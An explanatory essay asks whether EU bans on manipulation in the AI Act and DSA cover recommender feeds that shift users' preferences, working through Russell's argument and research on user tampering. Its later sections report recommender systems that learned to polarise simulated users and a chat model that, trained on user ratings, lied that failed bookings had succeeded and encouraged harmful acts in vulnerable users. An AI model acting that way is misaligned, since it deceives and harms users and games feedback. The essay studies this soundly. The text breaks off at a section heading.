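# Do EU bans on algorithmic manipulation cover recommender systems that change what users want?

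## How recommender systems work and which EU laws apply to them

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees on an online service, such as the next clip in a video feed, the posts at the top of a social network, or the products on a shop's front page. Platforms need it because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Controlling the order gives a company influence over what people notice and pick. In *Recommendation Power*, Franck and Peitz (2026) call this an allocation of scarce attention. For some years researchers have also asked whether these systems alter what people want. Two EU laws, the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, bear on that possibility.

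### From a pool of items to a feed

The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides recommendation into four stages. The platform first removes items that break its own rules. A fast search that takes little computing power then narrows the remaining pool, which can run to billions of items, to a set of candidates. A ranking model scores each candidate for the user at that moment. Finally, re-ranking adjusts the order for other reasons, such as keeping one creator from filling the whole screen.

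The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is one example. X released the feed's code on 20 January 2026, according to *X exposes algorithm secrets* by the marketing news site PPC Land. The repository, xAI's *X algorithm*, describes a feed that draws candidate posts from accounts the user follows and from a search of a worldwide pool. A single model then predicts how likely the user is to react to each candidate in each of several ways.

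Those predictions have to become one number. On most platforms, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), the score is mainly a weighted sum of the predicted probabilities that the user will click, comment, share and so on. A small version for a video feed looks like this:

score = (w₁ × probability of a click) + (w₂ × probability of a like) + (w₃ × expected seconds of watch time)

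The model predicts the probability of a click, the probability of a like and the expected watch time, and the company chooses their weights, w₁, w₂ and w₃. Suppose it sets them at 1, 5 and 0.01. A video with a 30% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a like and 20 expected seconds of watch time scores 0.30 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.60. A second video, with a 15% chance of a click, a 6% chance of a like and 90 expected seconds, scores 0.15 + 0.30 + 0.90 = 1.35. The second video ranks higher, but it would rank lower if the company counted only clicks.

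In practice, platforms sometimes give some kinds of engagement far more weight than others. In 2023 Twitter became the first major social media platform to publish its formula, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, takes the proportions from a readme file found by Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist. At face value, a like counted for half a retweet, a reply counted for 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered counted for 75. Weights like these favour posts that start conversations, friendly or not. For the 2026 code, the only reading available is a blogger's post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. It puts a like at 0.5 and each predicted second of viewing at 0.004, so 125 predicted seconds add as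 much to the score as a like predicted with certainty. The blogger cautions against treating that as an exchange rate for behaviour.

The platform logs how the user responds to the feed. For example, the user skips the first video after two seconds, then watches the next to the end and likes it. Each record pairs the model's inputs with the user's response, and engineers train the next version of the model on millions of these records. The records are incomplete because they only cover items that an earlier version ranked high enough to show.

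The same loop makes it hard to determine a feed's effects from its code. Twitter's code gave paying subscribers a bonus in the score, but the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that their actual gain in reach could have been less than double or more than fourfold, depending on the user and the tweet. Only Twitter could measure the gain, by running an A/B test, in which a company gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions of a product and compares the results.

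Clicks, likes, watch time and return visits are collectively called engagement. Ideally, a company would measure whether users found an item worth their time, but logs don't record that. Companies use engagement as a proxy because they can collect billions of clicks immediately and at no cost, while few users ever answer a survey. At a day-long workshop, 18 participants from seven large platforms, several universities and a research institute discussed alternatives to engagement. Their report, *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), argues that other signals have much unrealised potential for both platforms and society, but that the quantity and quality of the data hinder their use at scale.

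Engagement also earns platforms money, because longer visits leave room for more advertisements. But it is rarely a platform's only aim. Franck and Peitz list fifteen objectives that can make recommendations differ from what an independent adviser would suggest. These include "engagement and retention", selling the platform's own products, creating advertising space and exerting ideological influence. Saying that a feed "maximises engagement" is therefore a simplification, and it is more accurate for some platforms than for others.

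### The next click and the longer run

The ranking model described so far estimates only how this user will react to this item now. Engineers train it by comparing its predictions with the logged reactions and adjusting it to reduce the error, which does not depend on what the user does next week.

Reinforcement learning instead trains a recommender system to seek the largest total reward over a series of recommendations. After each recommendation, the system receives a numerical reward based on some measure of engagement, and training strengthens the patterns of choice that bring the largest total. Later rewards usually count for somewhat less, but an early recommendation can still be credited for clicks that come much later. Choosing items for their effect on total future engagement, and not only on the next click, is called long-horizon optimisation.

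Ranking by the next click and maximising total clicks can produce different feeds. Suppose a feed has ten places to fill in sequence. If it shows only travel clips, the user clicks on half of them, or five. The first episode of a drama series has only a 40% chance of a click, but once it has appeared in her feed, she clicks on 60% of the episodes that follow. Starting with the drama therefore yields an average of 0.4 + (9 × 0.6) = 5.8 clicks. A system that ranks by the next click opens with travel, while a system trained by reinforcement learning on enough sequences of this kind will open with the drama. The expected number of clicks is the same whether she loves the series or is clicking because a cliffhanger is nagging at her.

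A company can also pursue long-term goals without reinforcement learning. The Knight-Georgetown Institute gives the example of variety. A monotonous feed may hold people's attention better today but spoil the experience over time, so engineers add a re-ranking rule to prevent monotony. The engineers account for the long-term effect, while the model still predicts only the next reaction.

The toy case also depends on a distinction between behaviour and preference, which the arithmetic does not show. Behaviour is what a user does on a given occasion, while a preference is something she wants or likes that lasts beyond it. Someone who watches clips until one in the morning and wishes she had gone to bed has behaved as the feed led her to, without necessarily wanting anything new. Someone who had no interest in boxing in January, but by June looks for it on other sites and buys a ticket to a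 match, has undergone a preference shift. The two women may look identical in the platform's log, because both spent more time watching than before. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence from outside the feed, such as survey answers or choices made elsewhere.

### The two laws

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sets common rules for AI systems across all sectors. It sorts uses of AI by risk, and Article 5 bans the riskiest. The European Commission counts nine banned practices, two of which matter here: harmful manipulation or deception, and harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* stresses that these bans apply to practices rather than technologies, so a recommender system is not unlawful in itself. The Act binds providers, who develop a system and put it on the EU market or into service there, and deployers,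 who use it professionally. A platform that builds and runs its own feed is both. It can't easily argue that a feed based on machine learning falls outside the Act, because the legal definition of an AI system lists recommendations among the typical outputs.

The two bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities could enforce them only from 2 August 2025. Fines can reach EUR 35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of EUR 100 billion, the maximum fine is EUR 7 billion. National authorities, often several in one country, were initially responsible for enforcement. A year after the bans began to apply, the Future of Privacy Forum found this arrangement fragmented and knew of no enforcement action under any of the bans.

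In July 2026 an amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gave the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, sole power to supervise AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform. The tracking service Digital Policy Alert dates the start of that power to 2 August 2026. The AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to open its systems and explain them, accept binding commitments, and impose the fines just described. A national authority that suspects a very large platform can now only ask the AI Office to act, and the Office must reply within four months. Smaller platforms mostly stay under national supervision.

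The Digital Services Act, Regulation (EU) 2022/2065, regulates online services rather than AI as such, so it would apply even to a feed sorted by a simple hand-written rule. Some of its rules cover platforms of every size, but the most prominent ones form a special regime for the biggest, as the law professor Peers (2026) explains. The Commission designates a service as a very large online platform once it reaches 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population. The special regime consists largely of duties of care and openness rather than outright bans. For example, very large platforms must identify and reduce the systemic risks their recommender systems create, and the European Parliament points to a further duty to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling. The Commission enforces the special regime, and national authorities deal with the smaller platforms. Article 74,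 as reproduced in the compliance firm Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, caps the fine for a very large platform that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules at 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. The first very large platforms had to comply from August 2023. All but the smallest of the others followed on 17 February 2024, as The Verge's *The EU’s tough new moderation rules* reported.

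### Articles, recitals, guidelines and rulings

Much of the argument over these laws depends on whether a given sentence is in an article or a recital. Both laws are regulations, so their articles bind companies in every member state without a national law to implement them. The numbered recitals before the articles give the legislature's reasons. A recital alone creates no obligation, but it helps regulators and judges interpret the articles, as the guide *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains.

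The 2026 amendment shows why the difference between articles and recitals matters. An article gives the AI Office sole competence over AI in very large platforms. Only a recital says that the "first point of entry" for assessing these systems should be the risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits that the Digital Services Act already requires. The recital also preserves the AI Office's power to investigate and punish breaches of the AI Act afterwards. A platform could therefore cite the recital to argue that regulators should begin with its Digital Services Act documents, but not to claim an exemption from Article 5.

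The recital also allows information obtained under one law to be used to enforce the other only if the company agrees. This restriction is binding only for information the AI Office collects under its new investigative powers, which an article confines to the purposes of the AI Act. The Commission could therefore be running both investigations into the same company's feed and still have to gather evidence separately for each.

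The Commission published its guidelines on prohibited AI practices (the Guidelines) on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. They rank below the articles and recitals, and explain with examples how the Commission interprets Article 5. They are not binding, and the Commission acknowledges, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes, that the authoritative interpretation belongs to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Guidelines have probably carried more weight in practice since the summer of 2026, because the Commission now decides which of the largest platforms to pursue under the ban. Previously, national authorities enforced the ban on every platform, and any of them could interpret it differently.

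Under both laws, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and give it a chance to reply before establishing a breach and imposing a fine. The company can challenge the decision before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase the fine. A court's interpretation of an article overrides the Guidelines.

In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell argued that software trained to maximise clicks learns to change its users, because people with more predictable tastes click more. How much of this argument holds for real feeds? Would any such changes to users break Article 5 of the AI Act, fall under the duties of the Digital Services Act, or be covered by neither?

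## The argument in Human Compatible, step by step

Russell (2019) makes the argument in a single paragraph of *Human Compatible*, beginning on page 8. The book is about how people can keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Shortly before this paragraph, he recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as moonshine in September 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction within a day. Russell takes this as a warning against betting that AI will fail, then turns to social media as a small, present-day example of what success could bring.

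Russell writes that companies typically design content-selection algorithms to maximise click-through, the probability that a user clicks on the items in front of her. He argues that the solution "is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to offer her things she likes to click on. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to click more predictably. He lists the resurgence of fascism and, potentially, the end of the European Union and NATO among the consequences, though he allows that the code had "a helping hand from some humans".

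That paragraph contains five separate claims:

1. The system maximises engagement.
2. What it shows changes users' preferences, and not only what they do that day.
3. Training finds this influence and uses it.
4. The change makes users more predictable, and so more likely to click.
5. More predictable often means more extreme, which harms users and society.

### What would refute each step

The first step is true of a platform if engagement carries most of the weight in the score the company uses to train and tune its feed, even if the score includes other objectives. A platform whose engineers regularly gave up clicks for something else they valued would be a counterexample. Replacing clicks with a worthier measure might not help, though. Later in the book, Russell expects similar trouble from a machine whose goal is to raise users' scores on regular happiness surveys.

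The second step requires a feed to change tastes in a way that outlasts the session. Russell distinguishes preference updates from preference changes, which makes this harder to show. Someone who tries boxing clips and enjoys them may only have learned what she liked all along, which is a preference update. In a preference change, her wants shift for some reason other than new evidence about what they already were. If a platform randomly assigned users to different feeds for a year, and the groups still wanted the same things when they later chose elsewhere, that would count heavily against the step.

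Only some kinds of training reward a system for influencing its users. Simple supervised learning trains a model only to predict the next reaction, so it does not reward the model for changing the user, and Russell concedes in an endnote that it may not have the effect. He makes an exception for companies that combine it with A/B testing. Suppose two versions of a feed both predict only the next click, but one happens to nudge its users towards tastes that are easier to serve. Its users click more over a two-month test, so the company keeps that version, and later tests repeat the process. The company thereby selects for influence on users, even though the training did not reward it.

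In the same endnote, Russell is firmer about two other methods. He writes that reinforcement learning will have the effect, and so will bandit algorithms, which try out different items and move towards those that earn the most reward. Either method needs some representation of the user's state, but a history of her interactions is enough. "Will" is a strong word, especially for bandits, which in their standard form count only the immediate reward. The third step would fail for a given feed if engineers could remove the feed's influence on users' later tastes, retrain it, and get the same recommendations.

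A user whose wants are easier to predict may click more because the feed can more often show her what she wants. Suppose that each evening a user is in the mood for either cookery or football, with equal chances, and clicks on 80% of the clips that match her mood and 10% of those that don't. A feed that can't tell her mood averages (0.5 × 0.8) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 clicks per clip. If she came to want football every evening, the average would rise to 0.8, although she would be no keener on clips than before. The gain would be smaller if her first few clicks revealed her mood. Predictability alone doesn't raise clicks, since a user who never clicks is perfectly predictable. The fourth step therefore fails if long exposure leaves users no easier to predict, or makes them easier to predict without raising their engagement. In a later chapter Russell describes the same case as making preferences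 "easier to satisfy", which would also cover a user who became less choosy.

The last step has the least support in the passage. Russell backs the link between predictability and extremism only with a parenthetical remark that it is hard to imagine a category of articles that die-hard centrists are likely to click on. Researchers could test this with platform logs. If a model predicts the clicks of a moderate who loves gardening as well as it predicts those of a partisan, then pressure towards predictability isn't pressure towards extremes. The political consequences are a further claim about history, and they have many other possible causes. That claim would look doubtful if groups that barely use social media had become more extreme at the same rate. Neither finding would undermine the first four steps, because a feed could still turn a woman with wide interests into a dependable consumer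 of gardening clips.

### An effect that nobody has to intend

In Russell's account, the algorithm learns to change people's tastes by trial and error, without any engineer intending it. This can happen because a click counts the same whether the earlier clips were good or changed the viewer. Russell writes that the reinforcement learning systems behind click-through cannot reason about people and have no real notion that people exist.

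People can know about an effect they did not intend. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's summary of one of his talks, Russell gives researchers the benefit of the doubt about their intentions. But once an algorithm earns a lot of money, there is pressure to leave it alone, and researchers who notice the effect may lack the power to change it.

The harm also differs from ordinary deception. A false advertisement leads to one bad purchase, and the buyer can later see, by her own standards, that it misled her. A preference shift changes those standards, so she may then choose exactly what she wants every time and have no complaint.

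The book isn't entirely consistent about the mechanism. In a chapter on the misuse of AI, Russell describes systems that tailor messages to what a person probably knows, track whether she reads them, and use her response to improve the next attempt to influence her. He attributes the effect of social media on political opinion to this process. The goal in that chapter is to persuade her, whereas in the first chapter her opinions matter only because they affect her clicks.

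### The feed as a warning about fixed objectives

Russell calls the usual approach to AI the "standard model", in which people supply a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He objects that people can't write down everything they care about, and that the best solution to an incomplete objective often pushes whatever they left out to an extreme. He imagines a self-driving car that is told to reach the airport as fast as possible and drives at 180 miles per hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes as hard as it can and swerves through the traffic. The objective doesn't include danger, so the car drives more dangerously whenever that saves time.

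A feed's objective is engagement, which leaves out stable tastes and civil politics, among other things. Russell also explains why a machine might change what people expect and want rather than their circumstances. Changing someone's circumstances takes money or force, which a computer can't easily supply. Software that is in contact with her for hours every day can change her expectations and desires much more easily. He calls the damage from social media a "foretaste" because fairly unintelligent algorithms caused it.

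The book's example about feeds and its thesis about fixed objectives need separate evidence. Fixed objectives could be dangerous elsewhere even if feeds don't change preferences, and proof that feeds do change them wouldn't show that every incomplete objective ends badly.

Russell's remedy is to build machines that are uncertain about what people want and must keep learning it from how people behave. Preference change is a problem for this design too, because a machine that aims to satisfy people could do so by making them easier to satisfy. He considers it impossible to ban all preference change, since any useful machine alters its user's experiences and, through them, what the user wants. He suggests that machines could learn which processes of change people would accept.

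### Mental security and rules on design

Most of the book's practical proposals on manipulation concern truth. Russell suggests a right to mental security, meaning "the right to live in a largely true information environment". He finds no such right in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose Article 19 protects the freedom to impart information, including false information. Because nobody wants a Ministry of Truth, he looks mainly to institutions that reward honesty. Fact-checkers could have professional standards and licences. Platforms could let users choose to see only sources that subscribe to a code of conduct. Review sites could copy the hotel sites that accept reviews only from guests who booked and paid for a room. He would also consider legal penalties for fabricated recordings of real people.

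These measures would hardly affect the mechanism on page 8. A feed could consist entirely of accurate clips and still narrow a viewer's tastes.

The proposal that does address this is in part of one sentence near the end of the book, where Russell expects eventual rules against designs that "consistently manipulate preferences or produce addictive behavior". He contrasts drug companies, which must show through clinical trials that a product is safe and effective, with software companies, which can release an update to billions of people without any outside check. He doesn't say how a regulator would recognise a manipulated preference. This would be hard because, as he notes, businesses already mould preferences through advertising and society accepts it.

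### The question of evidence

In April 2021 Zach Freitas-Groff, writing as zdgroff (2021), asked the Effective Altruism Forum for evidence of the argument in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* He accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell described, but doubted that current ones did. He thought that making people more predictable was hard, and that any gain from it would be lost in noise or be tiny compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. He also distinguished gaining information from changing preferences. A user who discovers a YouTube channel may click on its other videos, which makes her more predictable without changing her tastes.

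A participant called reallyeli offered a simpler explanation: people click on extreme political content, so an algorithm that maximises clicks shows it to them, and watching it makes them more extreme. Freitas-Groff replied that he also favoured this explanation and couldn't work out why Russell rejected it.

Their exchange separates two readings of the argument. On the weak reading, feeds influence what people want, perhaps only as a side effect of giving them what they click on. On the strong reading, training selects for making people predictable, so a feed without this effect would have shown different things. Evidence that heavy users become more extreme would support the weak reading but can't establish the strong one, because reallyeli's explanation also predicts that change.

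Another participant, SamClarke, thought it did not matter whether an algorithm radicalises people "intentionally", because the company deploys whichever model does best in training, and changing users may be a good way to do well. In response, reallyeli dropped the word and asked whether training would select a model that showed extreme content less often if such content did not make people's views more predictable. The answer, reallyeli guessed, was probably no, because extreme content also gets clicks in the short term. This is the best objection in the thread, since it grants that feeds may radicalise people and still leaves the strong reading without support.

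The nearest thing to evidence for the strong reading was a Facebook paper Flodorner cited on using reinforcement learning to adjust notifications. Facebook's choice of method suggested at least some planning ahead, which in theory could reward the system for changing users' preferences. But Flodorner couldn't tell from the paper whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well. Nobody in the thread offered measurements showing that users had become more predictable.

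Two participants proposed experiments. Freitas-Groff would give one group a recommender system and another group none, then put both in the same environment and see whether the first had become more predictable. He acknowledged that this wouldn't separate preferences from information. The other participant, reallyeli, would let an algorithm choose between an item with a high chance of a click and one with a lower chance that polarises the people who do click. An algorithm that picked the polarising item would be giving up clicks now for a change in the user, as the strong reading predicts. However, reallyeli didn't know whether any natural item fits that description.

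### Russell's later versions

Some later versions of the argument need only the weak reading. In January 2020 Quanta Magazine illustrated Russell's ideas with YouTube, where one researcher had found that videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. The article described the algorithm as amplifying people's impulses and so making them easier to satisfy. A drift from jogging to ultramarathons fits reallyeli's explanation just as well. According to *Social media*, an article in Computing, Russell claimed in his 2021 BBC Reith Lectures that these algorithms already surpass any dictator in history at changing what people take in. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), he stressed that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can change a person's beliefs and preferences a great deal. Listening to a radio station all day could have the same effect.

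Russell and three other researchers stated the strong reading most carefully in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan et al., 2022). They start from the weak claim that whatever a recommender system shows will influence its users, then argue that systems trained by long-horizon optimisation have a direct incentive to shift users' preferences. They want designers to estimate the shifts a system would cause before deploying it.

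*Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (Russell, 2023) leaves that condition out. Russell told a US Senate forum that recommender systems gradually modify people's preferences and personalities to make them more predictable consumers of content, and he listed this among risks that researchers had studied extensively. He called it an early case of the King Midas problem, named after the king whose wish was granted exactly as he had worded it. He distinguished it from the risk of manipulation by chatbots, which may acquire human-like goals such as persuasion from the text they imitate. According to an undated interview summary by getAbstract, he went further and called social media the clearest proof that misaligned AI already does harm. According to the 2022 paper, the direct incentive depends on how a company trains its feed, and Russell's statement contained no evidence about how any platform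 did so.

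## When training rewards a system for changing its users

The same change in a user can earn a system a large reward under one training objective and none under another. Researchers work out which objectives reward such a change by using a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a situation that changes step by step, partly by chance and partly in response to someone's choices. It is the standard way to set up reinforcement learning, and it can also represent the first four steps of Russell's argument, from a system pursuing engagement to users clicking more.

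### Preferences as part of the state

A Markov decision process for a feed has five parts:

- The state describes the situation just before the feed shows an item. It includes the user's history on the platform and her current preferences.
- The action is the item that the feed shows.
- The reward is the engagement that follows, such as 1 for a click and 0 for no click.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of each possible next state, given the current state and the item. A preference shift is a move to a state in which her preferences are different.
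- The discount factor, γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one.

A policy is a rule that picks an item in every state. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected total

J = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first item, r₁ the reward for the next, and so on. If γ is 0, only the next click counts. If γ is 0.9, a click ten items later counts for about 0.35 of a click now.

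Preferences do not appear in this formula. They affect the total only through clicks.

A real system can't observe preferences either. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, give the example of two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photographs. Their logs are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore add hidden preferences to their model. Each recommendation affects the user's later preferences, which in turn affect her later clicks. Training can reward a policy for increasing clicks by changing preferences, even if the software contains no explicit model of what anyone wants, as long as certain items regularly lead to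 more clicks later.

### When reshaping a user pays

Suppose a neutral feed gets 0.5 clicks per item indefinitely. A reshaping feed starts with five items that the user likes less. These get only 0.3 clicks each, but they change her tastes so that every later item gets 0.8.

A system that optimises for the next click never changes her tastes. At the first item, it stays neutral because 0.5 is higher than 0.3. Her tastes don't change, so the comparison is the same at every later item.

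Over a fixed run of n items, the neutral feed gets 0.5n clicks. The reshaping feed gets 1.5 + 0.8(n − 5) if the run is at least five items long. After eight items, the neutral feed leads 4.0 clicks to 3.9. After nine, the reshaping feed leads 4.7 to 4.5, and its lead grows by 0.3 with each further item.

If the feed never ends, the discount factor γ determines whether the neutral or the reshaping feed has the higher total. The neutral feed's total is 0.5 ÷ (1 − γ), and the reshaping feed's is (0.3 + 0.5γ⁵) ÷ (1 − γ). The reshaping feed's total is higher when γ⁵ is greater than 0.4, which means γ is above about 0.83.

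| Discount factor | Neutral feed | Reshaping feed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 2.50 | 2.32 |
| 0.9 | 5.00 | 5.95 |
| 0.99 | 50.0 | 77.5 |

Five clips are unlikely to change anyone's lasting tastes, though. If the change took 500 items, with the same click rates, reshaping the user would bring more reward only if the system optimised over at least 834 items, or used a discount factor above about 0.998. A system that optimises over one evening's session would gain no reward from reshaping its user. Long-horizon optimisation is therefore a matter of degree, and the horizon has to be long compared with the time it takes to change a person.

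The example is also relevant to the fourth step. A user whose chance of clicking rises from 10% to 50% becomes harder to predict, because both outcomes are now equally likely, but she is worth five times as much to the platform. Russell's phrase "easier to satisfy" therefore fits the mathematics better than "more predictable".

### A simulated feed that polarises its users

The arithmetic shows that a reshaping policy can score higher, but a learning algorithm still has to find it. Kasirzadeh and Evans tested this with a simulated feed that recommended 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Each simulated user started with set chances of clicking on each kind of article. A "strong left" user had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other kinds.

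The researchers built in one way for the feed to change people. Whenever it showed a partisan an article from the opposing side, her chance of clicking on her own side's articles rose on average, up to a maximum of 75%. This greatly simplifies findings that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation. The learner used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action by trial and error. Its discount factor was 0.999, so it gave later clicks almost full weight over 30 items.

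For roughly the first quarter of the run, the trained system showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed what kind of users they were. In the second quarter it showed them mostly right-wing articles, although they rarely clicked on them. It then showed them mostly left-wing articles, which they now liked more than before. Right-wing users got the same sequence with left and right swapped. The pattern also appeared with users whose starting preferences had not occurred in training.

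This is close to the experiment that reallyeli proposed in the forum thread, and the algorithm did give up likely clicks to polarise people. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a system exploits "user tampering" if its policy differs from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had not affected later preferences. The centrist user is close to a control, because the simulation offered no way of changing this user. The system recommended what the user already liked.

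It is less clear how much the system gained by polarising people. The researchers also ran a crude alternative, which chose sources at random for the first third of the run and then stuck to whichever had the best record. It earned a similar number of clicks. They find this worrying because repeated training still led to the polarising policy when a less polarising one would have done about as well. But the similar result also fits Freitas-Groff's suspicion in the same thread that the gain from changing people would be small. The comparison is imperfect, since about three of the ten random choices would have come from the opposing side and had some polarising effect.

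One possible remedy is to estimate a user's tastes at the start and reward the system for the clicks those tastes would predict, rather than for her actual clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that if she takes up politics of her own accord, the feed will still treat her as uninterested. A good remedy has to separate changes that the feed caused from changes that would have happened anyway, the problem Carroll and colleagues took up in 2022.

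### Short-sighted training is not always safe

Another obvious remedy, setting the discount factor to 0 so that training counts only the next click, can fail, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) found in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it receives. They say an incentive is present if such a change would improve the algorithm's score. They call the incentive "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as though it weren't there, and "revealed" if the algorithm would learn to act on it, given enough capacity and training.

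One of their tests is a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses the learner half a point now but gains it one point on the next turn. Constant cooperation averages 0 points a turn, and constant defection averages −0.5. A learner that ignores the future should still defect every time, and ordinary short-sighted learners almost always did.

The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training. It runs many learners side by side, periodically replaces the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, and randomly adjusts their settings. Each learner was as short-sighted as before, but now many of them cooperated. Learners that happened to cooperate were already benefiting from it when the outer loop compared scores, so it copied them. Cooperation was more common with large populations and frequent comparisons. Russell's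 endnote describes the same kind of selection, with A/B tests as the outer loop.

Short-sighted Q-learning sometimes failed even without an outer loop. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. Because it usually repeated its last move, it mostly cooperated right after cooperating, when payoffs were higher. It then credited the current move with the benefit of the previous one.

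Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender and scored it on how accurately it predicted users' clicks, so more predictable users directly raised its score. In the simulation, seeing a topic at the top of the page always increased a user's interest in it, and users who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, accuracy rose faster and users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only among learners that were right more than 60% of the time. Among less accurate learners, the outer loop was associated with less drift.

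Drift also occurred without the outer loop, because the researchers had built it into the environment. Not all of the drift was a change in what people wanted. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated the service. A platform's audience can become more predictable because less predictable people leave, even if nobody's preferences change.

The researchers tried moving learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from changes it had caused. This largely worked in the small tests but not in the news recommender.

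Large platforms do have outer loops. In *Experimenting, Fast and Slow*, a paper from Meta, Feng, Daulton and colleagues (2025) note that companies use A/B tests to tune the ranking policies of recommender systems, and that decision-makers generally care about long-term effects. The paper is about Bayesian optimisation, which uses the results so far to choose the next settings to test. Krueger and colleagues consider this a weaker kind of outer loop than their population-based training, because theirs copies a learner's internal parameters as well as its settings. An A/B test can select for influence on users only if one of the tested versions happens to have it.

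### Drift without planning

A feed can also shift tastes when nothing in its training rewards the shift. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, represent a user's preferences and each item as arrows of length 1 in the same space. The user's affinity for an item runs from −1, when the arrows point in opposite directions, to 1, when they coincide. After each recommendation her preferences move towards an item she likes, or away from one she dislikes, by an amount proportional to her affinity. In symbols,

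new p = p + η(p · q)q, rescaled to length 1

where p stands for her preferences, q for the item, p · q for her affinity, and η for how impressionable she is.

Suppose the feed keeps showing her the same kind of item. If her affinity for it starts at 0.5 and η is 0.1, it reaches about 0.83 after ten showings and 0.97 after twenty, even though the feed has only given her something she already liked. If she had started with a slight dislike, the same repetition would have turned it into a strong one.

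In this model, a recommender gains very little by planning ahead. Dean and Morgenstern prove that any policy that finds an item the user likes and keeps recommending it soon does almost as well as possible. The feed maximises approval, and the user's tastes change in a way that makes her easier to please, but the training has not selected for changing her. The same policy would show her the same item if her tastes were fixed. This is a mathematical version of reallyeli's simpler explanation for radicalisation.

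A shorter horizon would remove the incentive in the simulated political feed but do nothing about this drift. Dean and Morgenstern suggest choosing a mixture of items that leaves the user's preferences roughly unchanged. That requires a varied enough catalogue and a good estimate of her initial tastes, which is hard to get because her tastes are already changing while the feed measures them.

Their results depend on the assumption that enjoying something makes a person want more of it. But they cite evidence that people quickly get bored with very similar recommendations, which would push tastes the other way. A simulation can't show which effect is stronger in real users, so answering that requires field experiments.

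### Language models that target the users they can influence

Some larger learning systems have also learned to influence people in ways nobody asked for. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that had already had safety training. The model talked to simulated users, and another language model supplied the users' ratings. The researchers then trained the chat model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

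In one of the four kinds of conversation, the chat model tried to book a trip with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Admitting the error tended to bring bad ratings, so the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. In therapy-like conversations, users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, gave good ratings for encouragement, and the model learned to encourage them. Harmful behaviour of this kind appeared within a few rounds of training, and the researchers also found it in other models, with up to 27 billion parameters.

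In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of users rewarded bad advice. The model learned to identify these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while treating nearly everyone else properly. The descriptions suggested that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held when the researchers removed that hint. The trained model did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

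The countermeasures only partly worked. Adding safety examples made little difference, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. But in the booking conversations, the model being trained stopped lying and began to discourage people from taking the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

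The most relevant finding for feeds is that an average can hide harm to a small group. A company that tests a new feed on all its users could see average satisfaction rise while a few vulnerable users do worse. Another finding is that software can learn manipulative tactics without anyone intending it, a possibility the Commission's Guidelines on Article 5 also cover.

The study is weaker evidence of preference shifts. The therapy conversations consisted of a single reply, so the model was exploiting a weakness the user already had. Another set of conversations was closer to Russell's third step. Users were undecided about something harmful, such as trying cigarettes, and those who went ahead tended to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made more users go ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up was unrealistic,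 and all their users were simulated. They also tried planning over up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm over one or two, which they attribute to unstable training. They expect better methods to make long-horizon manipulation more effective.

### What large platforms train their feeds to do

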